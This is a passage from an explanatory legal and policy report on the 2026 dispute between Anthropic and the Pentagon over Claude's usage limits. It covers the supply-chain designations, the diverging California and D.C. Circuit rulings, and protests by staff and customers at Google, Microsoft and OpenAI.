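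If Ramasamy is right, OpenAI's claim is stronger than its critics allowed, because OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. OpenAI's complaint that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies would also fit Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to supply models only through the cloud matters less. thezvi reports that Anthropic saw no real difference there, because its own models would have run in the cloud anyway.

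By "guardrails", OpenAI meant kinds of protection, and by that count it may well have had more than Anthropic. But that wording hid the fact that Anthropic had the stronger contractual ban. The additions of 2 March greatly strengthened OpenAI's surveillance terms but did not change its weapons clause. Outsiders cannot settle the comparison without the full contracts and a description of what OpenAI's filters do.

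### The order to military contractors

In the same post of 27 February, Hegseth announced that "effective immediately" no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to the March opinion, this would literally mean that a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could no longer be a defence contractor. Amazon, whose cloud made Claude available for classified work, also sells to the military and would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic.

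The formal orders were much narrower. The determination of 3 March under Section 3252 barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The removal order of 5 March extended to all Pentagon systems and all contractors' work for the department, but it did not mention contractors' other business. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under the 2018 supply-chain act, and the company's challenge was still pending on 28 August, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

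At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he knew of no law that would authorise it. When the judge asked why Hegseth had made a statement with no legal effect, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." He said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for dealings with Anthropic separate from their military work. He also agreed that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system.

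On the day of the post, Anthropic had similarly said that a designation under Section 3252 could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and could not affect other customers. Both the statute and the government's concession support this reading.

Hegseth's post still led law firms to advise government contractors to review their use of Claude and prepare alternatives. Trade associations did not know whether their members could keep offering Claude to purely commercial customers. This caution was rational even for a contractor whose lawyers thought the ban was void. The court noted that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and could have enforced the post by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. The government's lawyer also refused to agree to an order blocking the ban, because the department was "continuing to assess the situation".

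### The charge that Anthropic was "woke"

On 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety research. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic for Pentagon work, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization."

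In his January memorandum, Hegseth treated ideology and usage policies as separate matters. He wrote that diversity programmes and "social ideology" had no place in the department, which should avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" that made their answers less truthful. He then demanded models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. Usage policies restrict what a customer may do with a model, so even a model that gives neutral answers could come with a contract that forbids mass surveillance.

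Three days later, Hegseth combined the two demands in his speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He said the Pentagon would judge models on whether they were accurate, useful and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Under that wording, any restriction on use could now count as ideological. Duffy told Hendrix, "I don't know when contracts became woke."

Michael gave four reasons in his memorandum for raising Anthropic's risk level: the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude during an operation. He did not cite politically slanted answers as a reason. He did warn that a hostile supplier could hide biases in a model, and the government later warned in a filing that Anthropic might secretly change Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Both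 warnings concern what Anthropic might do in future, and neither is evidence that Claude had given soldiers left-wing answers.

Anthropic's limits also fit the label badly. The company allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work, and Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons. Anthropic cites the Constitution in objecting to warrantless monitoring of Americans, and people on the right have often made the same objection.

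A milder version of the charge is partly true. In his emails to Michael, Amodei defended the limits mainly by pointing to how the models fail. He made this argument even about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The "product safety judgment" that its source described to reporters was therefore only part of the explanation, and moral conviction was another. If "ideological" means acting on principles that the customer does not share, the word fits Anthropic, but it also fits the Pentagon, whose demand that no supplier limit a lawful use is also a principle.

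### Claims that hold up

The Pentagon said throughout that it could choose its own suppliers, and it was right. Lin (2026) wrote in her order of 26 March that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other companies by lawful means. Anthropic never disputed this. In his public refusal, Amodei also accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

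The record also supports several of Anthropic's claims. The company said the talks had failed over two exceptions, which matches the court's account. It said it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the emails show that Amodei had repeatedly offered this in private. Its statement that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations" is harder to check, because the government's files do not show what the Anthropic executive meant by asking Palantir about the Maduro raid.

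### Why the public accounts and the documents diverge

Secrecy is the most obvious cause. Duffy described the quarrel as "a contractual dispute where no one's seen the contract". thezvi assumed that Anthropic could not safely publish its terms without the Pentagon's permission. Each side could therefore describe the terms in its own way, and the other could not quote them in reply. The lawsuit brought out emails and memoranda, but the contracts remained mostly unpublished.

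Slogans also distorted the public debate, since each side tended to leave out details that weakened its case. The negotiators spent weeks on phrases such as "as appropriate", which decide whether a clause restricts anything but are hard to explain in a post on X. In public, "veto" replaced a procedure for requesting exceptions, and "mass surveillance" replaced a disagreement about purchased data. The veto claim would have alarmed readers less if they had known that Anthropic had offered exceptions. Foreign intelligence files also routinely contain Americans' data, which is why a Pentagon lawyer might hesitate over a ban.

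The speakers were also addressing people outside the negotiations. The court concluded that Trump and Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and that their intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. A sweeping threat serves that purpose better than an accurate one, because a nervous contractor may drop Claude before anyone tests the order in court. OpenAI had a reason to stress how similar its red lines were to Anthropic's, because it had to reassure staff and users who feared that it had accepted what Anthropic refused. Amodei was writing for employees and customers as well as for Hegseth.

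Both men also changed their tone depending on whom they were addressing. Two days after calling Anthropic hostile in his memorandum, Michael thanked Amodei for being quick with a draft. Amodei was respectful in his emails to Michael but scathing in the leaked memo to his own staff.

Court proceedings led the government to narrow its claims, because a judge can ask which law supports a statement and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. The government reduced its claim about an "approval role" to one conversation about exceptions, and conceded that the ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal effect. But that concession came 25 days after Hegseth's post, in a courtroom, where far fewer people would hear it. By late August, Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban.

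## The legal power to exclude a supplier, and what the courts decided

No law obliges the Pentagon to keep buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, so it could have stopped using Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. Instead it designated Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, after also threatening to use the Defense Production Act. Each of these powers requires officials to make a different finding, affects different customers and is challenged in a different court. These differences explain much of why Anthropic won in California in August 2026 and lost in Washington, D.C., four weeks later.

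| Power | Trigger | Procedure | Reach | Where a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency prefers another supplier or other terms | Ordinary contract and purchasing rules | The agency's own purchases | Mainly the Court of Federal Claims; district courts for free-speech claims |
| Section 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Consultation, risk assessment, written finding, notice to Congress | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal district court |
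| The 2018 supply-chain act | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product | Written finding, with advance notice to the company unless the case is urgent | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Defense Production Act | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | A priority order that the company must accept | The goods or services ordered | No special court; normally a federal district court |

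### Declining to buy

The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon can let a contract expire, end it under its terms or pick a competitor without having to show that the old supplier was dangerous. It can also tell a contractor not to use a particular product on a particular job. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers acknowledged that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of contractors' programming work this way, without relying on Section 3252.

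Barring a company from all future contracts is a bigger step. The ordinary method is debarment, which under federal rules requires notice and a chance to respond. Debarment also stops contractors from giving the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf products. That exception might have let contractors keep using the ordinary commercial Claude, so the Pentagon had some reason to want a stronger power. Michael did not give this reason in his memorandum of 2 March, which contains the government's whole case for the designation.

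The Constitution also bars an agency from dropping a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern, unless the agency's interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

### Section 3252

Congress passed this law in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Senate committee's report mentioned counterfeit parts and malicious code. Under the law, the risk must be that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

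Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must then explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

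The exclusion covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Officials can enforce it by directing contractors to exclude a particular source or by refusing consent to a subcontract, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains. The exclusion does not apply to other agencies or to contractors' work on other systems.

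Section 3252 also has a clause that seems to bar court review. When the government restricts disclosure of its decision, no federal court may review action taken "under such authority". The legal website Lawfare argued that these words might bar review only of the decision to restrict disclosure, and that Anthropic had several other ways to bring a court challenge. The clause did not stop the California case, in which the government filed its entire record publicly.

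### The 2018 supply-chain act

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act has similar provisions, but its language is broader. The risk can come from "any person", not just an adversary, and the list of harmful acts includes "manipulate". An exclusion can cover all of the Pentagon's information systems, not only those used for national security.

In return, the company should normally receive notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion takes effect, which Section 3252 does not require. An agency can act first if national security is urgent. The company has 60 days to challenge the exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, without going to a trial court first, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

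Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called the act "rarely used", and the judges in Washington had almost no earlier decisions to guide them.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, would have forced Anthropic to supply the Pentagon rather than excluding it. A company that wilfully refuses an order under the Act commits a crime. Officials usually invoke it by marking a purchase order as a priority, and the company then has a short time to accept the order or explain why it cannot.

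The Act clearly allows the government to put its order ahead of other customers' orders for a product that a company already sells. It is less certain whether the government could have used the Act to get Claude for the Pentagon without Anthropic's two limits. Federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been harder to defend, because it would have required the company to make something new. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on these questions.

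### The California case

In California, Anthropic challenged three measures: Trump's order that every agency stop using its products, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it, and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Trump's order would even have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, according to her opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

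The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the president's post. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

On 27 August, Lin issued her final decision in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. The longest part of her decision concerns free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

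Government lawyers argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even in a negotiation.

Lin inferred the officials' motive from the timing of the punishments and from what the officials wrote. The punishments came the day after Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Lin also took the officials' complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a reference to public pressure. That is her least convincing inference, because Trump complained in the same sentence of his post about having to obey Anthropic's terms of service. The memorandum is better evidence because it was the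 official justification for the designation.

Lin rejected the government's claim that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly, because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company, so its refusal could not fully explain the outcome.

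Courts often judge the government more leniently when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin thought this leniency did not apply, because barring a company from every agency and ordering other firms to boycott it go far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient approach. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

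Anthropic also won on due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. Lin found that the government should have given notice first because the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and deprived it of the right to compete for federal work. She found notice especially important because the risk assessment rested on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access deployed models, which the company could easily have corrected. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in a case where the Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies without proper notice.

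The designation also failed under Section 3252 itself. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. A supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about contract terms. Hegseth had written that no milder measure was available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

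Finally, Lin thought the security explanation was a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government was also talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model, for sensitive work, which made little sense if the government feared sabotage.

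The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give it. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. The National Endowment for the Arts and a few other agencies won on every claim because they had done nothing.

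She nevertheless cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) and made the protection against the three measures permanent. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that Anthropic may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does less to justify a ban at civilian agencies or an order to contractors that the government's own lawyers did not defend.

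### The Washington case

Anthropic filed its petition in the D.C. Circuit the same day as the California lawsuit, and two days later asked the court to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the request on 8 April. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

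The refusal left open whether the designation was lawful. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery to the Pentagon. Lin's injunction had relied on the company's inability to affect a model after delivery. By including "before", the judges extended the question to training, which Anthropic fully controls.

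Axios reported that, at the 19 May hearing, Katsas said it did not matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because AI would by then be "totally different". Henderson saw no evidence of malice but called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

Meanwhile, the Pentagon corrected part of its procedure. It had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, after the exclusion began, and Anthropic responded. On 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. Anthropic filed a second petition against that refusal (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two cases.

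On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined him. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

### Katsas's reading of "manipulate"

Katsas began with the definition in the 2018 act, which is met if anybody might "manipulate" how a product is designed or operated and so "deny" its function. Anthropic decides through training how each version of Claude will behave, and it can train a version to refuse tasks that the Pentagon wants done. On this reading, such training manipulates the product and denies a function. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

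This was also the reply to Anthropic's point that it has no back door or "kill switch". The Pentagon will need new models because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic gets another chance to shape what Claude will do with each one.

The wording of the act supports this reading. Among the harmful actions it covers, Congress put "maliciously" before introducing an unwanted function but not before "manipulate", though it could have. It also wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary".

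The problem with this reading is its breadth. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it also runs its own filters, so it has at least as much power to "deny" a function as Anthropic does. If training a model is enough to create the risk, the defence secretary could exclude almost any AI supplier. The remaining protection is that the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures will not do.

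The majority did not apply that requirement strictly. Anthropic's models could be in many contractors' products, and checking every use would have caused "delay, expense, and uncertainty". Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead.

He also rejected the complaint about notice. Even if the Pentagon had been wrong to claim urgency, Anthropic had since seen the evidence, answered it and lost, so the court thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. This reasoning gives an agency little reason to provide advance notice. If it provides none, it will have publicly committed itself to the exclusion by the time it hears the company's answer, and may already be replacing the product.

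On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it would not accept a term that officials "deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words listed with it, as judges often do with a general word in a list. Those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe hostile and usually secret acts. She concluded that "manipulate" likewise requires someone to be intentionally subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow. In her view, Congress did not mean the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

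She added that, under the ruling, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give the secretary what he wanted or "risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's reading fits the purpose of a supply-chain law better. It would still let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that hid a harmful function in a model, but disagreements that a supplier states openly would be left to ordinary purchasing decisions. Its weakness is that a model's behaviour can hurt a military user even if its maker intended no harm. But the Pentagon can decline to buy an unsuitable product without calling the maker a security risk.

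The judges' politics explain only part of the result. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* points out that George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

### How two courts reached opposite results

The split was possible because Congress allows challenges under the 2018 act only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic could not bring all its claims in one court. Lin ruled on the two social media orders and the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the exclusion under the 2018 act.

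Because the definitions differed, the courts considered different questions. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might secretly subvert a system, while Katsas asked only whether it might manipulate a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and on this point both rulings could be correct.

The courts also emphasized different facts. Lin considered it crucial that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model and that the Pentagon tested each new one before use. Katsas focused on future versions. Neither judge denied the other's facts. Testing partly addresses Katsas's concern, because the Pentagon can reject a new version that refuses too much, but it would then be left with an old one.

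The two courts also had different procedural records, which helps to explain why one thought the errors serious and the other thought them harmless. Lin was reviewing a designation that the government had made without advance notice and without showing that it had considered milder measures. By September the Washington court had a second decision before it, made after Anthropic had responded.

The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive, because both courts considered the ultimatum, the refusal and Michael's memorandum. Lin found that public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, while Katsas found that the reason was the refusal to accept the contract term.

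Some of this gap comes from which speech each judge considered relevant. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's general support for AI regulation, which the company had voiced for years without losing its clearance. Lin focused mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. The measures also differed, since the social media orders were full of insults and reached companies and agencies that had nothing to do with the contract, while the exclusion under the 2018 act applied only to the Pentagon's own supply chain.

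The best evidence for Katsas's view is the ultimatum of 24 February. Two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted the clause. If the company had signed, he would probably not have designated it, however much he disliked its essays and interviews. But the memorandum supports Lin's view, because Michael wrote that Anthropic's conduct in the press had increased the risk, rather than attributing the risk to the refusal alone. Most likely, the refusal made some kind of exclusion probable and the publicity made the punishment harsher. That would justify much of Lin's ruling on the wider bans, but leave doubt about the narrower exclusion.

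### The request for a rehearing

Because of the Washington ruling, Anthropic's victory in California did not bring Claude back into the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October the company asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions and Lin's judgment.

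Courts rarely grant full-court rehearings, and a panel's possible mistake is not enough to justify one. Anthropic's case has better prospects than most because it concerns a little-tested law and a power that could affect every technology supplier. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) found three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expected it to rehear this one. The court had not decided by 20 November, when the article appeared.

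A rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment but would not by itself suspend the exclusion, which has been in force since March. Anthropic would have to win the rehearing or persuade the court to lift the exclusion in the meantime. If the court refuses to rehear the case, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

### What the rulings mean for a company that refuses a term

If another AI company refuses an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon may buy from another supplier, and neither court's ruling nor Henderson's dissent prevents that. The company would lose its own contract and perhaps future ones.

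If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can also keep the company's models out of contractors' work on its systems. Refusing politely and in private would not protect the company, because its motives do not matter. The exclusion would do the most harm if defence contractors were among its main customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it, including Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

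Lin's ruling would protect the rest of the company's business. The Pentagon could not use Section 3252 against a supplier merely for disagreeing openly, and the government could not ban it from civilian agencies to punish what it said. But other judges do not have to follow a district court's decision, so the company might have to sue and win the same argument again. It would also need evidence that officials were punishing its speech. Lin treated Anthropic's private statements to the Pentagon as protected speech too, but this motive would be harder to prove for a company that had never spoken publicly.

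Officials can also learn from these cases. A secretary who avoided insults, gave notice and wrote a memorandum only about the refused clause would be much harder to accuse of retaliation. The company's case would then depend mainly on how courts interpret "manipulate". If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence of deceptive or subversive conduct, and a company that openly refused a clause would lose only the Pentagon's business. None of these rulings settles whether the government could instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company sell without its limits on use.

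## How staff, customers and investors put pressure on companies

Employees and customers can press a company to refuse a Pentagon contract term by leaving or threatening to leave, although the Pentagon's powers make refusal expensive. Investors may push either way, since they lose money if the company alienates the government, its engineers or its users.

Employees have the most direct leverage over an AI company. The company depends on researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire, and its staff often hear about projects before outsiders do. They can resign, refuse to work on a project or tell the press about it.

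### Project Maven at Google, 2018

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied software that picked out objects in the video. Most of Google's employees learned of the company's involvement in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Nearly 4,000 employees eventually signed.

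Google's management at first defended the work, saying the software had no offensive purpose and only flagged images for people to review. Critics objected that an analyst who finds a vehicle sooner can also have it attacked sooner. About a dozen employees resigned that spring. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

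Giving way to the protesters cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although its executives had hoped it would lead to much more military business. Losing a group of AI researchers could easily have cost more. Google also gave the protesters less than they had asked for, since it finished the contract instead of cancelling it.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven after losing Google as a supplier. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Maven grew into the targeting platform that later included Claude. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

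### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit, Unit 8200, is roughly Israel's counterpart to the NSA. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid had been campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts since 2024. After the report, protesters camped on the company's campus and then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved.

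Microsoft also hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service already forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

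The Guardian's report probably mattered more than the staff protests. Staff had campaigned for over a year without getting Microsoft to cut off the services, and in May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that its products were used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft cut the services off seven weeks after the Guardian published specific allegations. The protests did make the story harder to ignore, and it is difficult to say what Microsoft would have done without them.

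Google's staff wanted a new rule in 2018, whereas Microsoft's staff could point to an existing rule and evidence that a customer had broken it. Microsoft could also check the allegations against its own business records without reading the customer's data. On a classified American network, a supplier might not have such records, and a journalist would find it much harder to get such evidence.

### The letters of early 2026

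In the last week of February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Nolan. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same red lines.

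The letter was meant to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other. If every supplier refused the same two uses, none would lose business to a more willing competitor. The plan failed almost immediately because OpenAI signed its agreement on the day Axios made its count.

Some OpenAI employees then criticised their own company. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI models with human intentions, called the restrictions in the contract "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Staff also asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to worried employees, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

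Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". One senior resignation is a small loss for a company of OpenAI's size, but its leaders had more reason to worry that others would follow, particularly as Anthropic was an obvious alternative employer.

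OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March but gave staff no say over how the military uses its models. At a company meeting the next day, Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the operation in Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." This account comes from a source who knew about the meeting and spoke to ABC News, and The Pulse of NH published it in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

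Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacity. They argued that punishing Anthropic would make the US less competitive in AI. In her March opinion, Judge Lin cited outside briefs like this one when describing the harm to the public, including the harm to open discussion of AI safety.

The Pentagon also took the opinions of AI engineers seriously. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), defence officials were furious about Amodei's public refusal because they thought he was playing to his own staff and to engineers at rival companies. They feared his refusal would "poison the well" for their dealings with those companies.

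### Google's classified deal

Google's staff protested again on 27 April, while the company was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. More than 600 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, their main argument was that Google could not monitor use on those networks, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

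Google agreed to the deal anyway. The deal allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted on 28 April that he was "incredibly ashamed". Alex Turner, also of DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter of the number in 2018.

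Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why the protest had failed this time. One who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that companies hope AI will replace some of them. She added that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed.

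Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could drop a small contract and expect no punishment. By April 2026 it had seen the government designate Anthropic, while OpenAI, xAI and others accepted the terms that Google's staff opposed. The four-fold drop in signatures may exaggerate the decline in opposition, because the second letter had been public for only a week and people now have more reason to fear for their jobs. Even so, fewer people were willing to act, and companies judge pressure by that number.

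### Customers who left ChatGPT

Customers can apply pressure without organising, since anyone can delete an app. Over the weekend after OpenAI's announcement, campaigners urged people to drop ChatGPT and switch to Claude. The best figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, and appear in Lee's (2026) post *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. From then until 3 March, the average daily uninstall rate was three times that of the previous 30 days. New US downloads fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold on Saturday, and users posted more than 5,000 of them on Monday.

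Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the Saturday and was still there on 3 March. On 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Some of the new users also paid, and Claude's in-app revenue rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday. Anthropic said that more people signed up that Monday than on any previous day.

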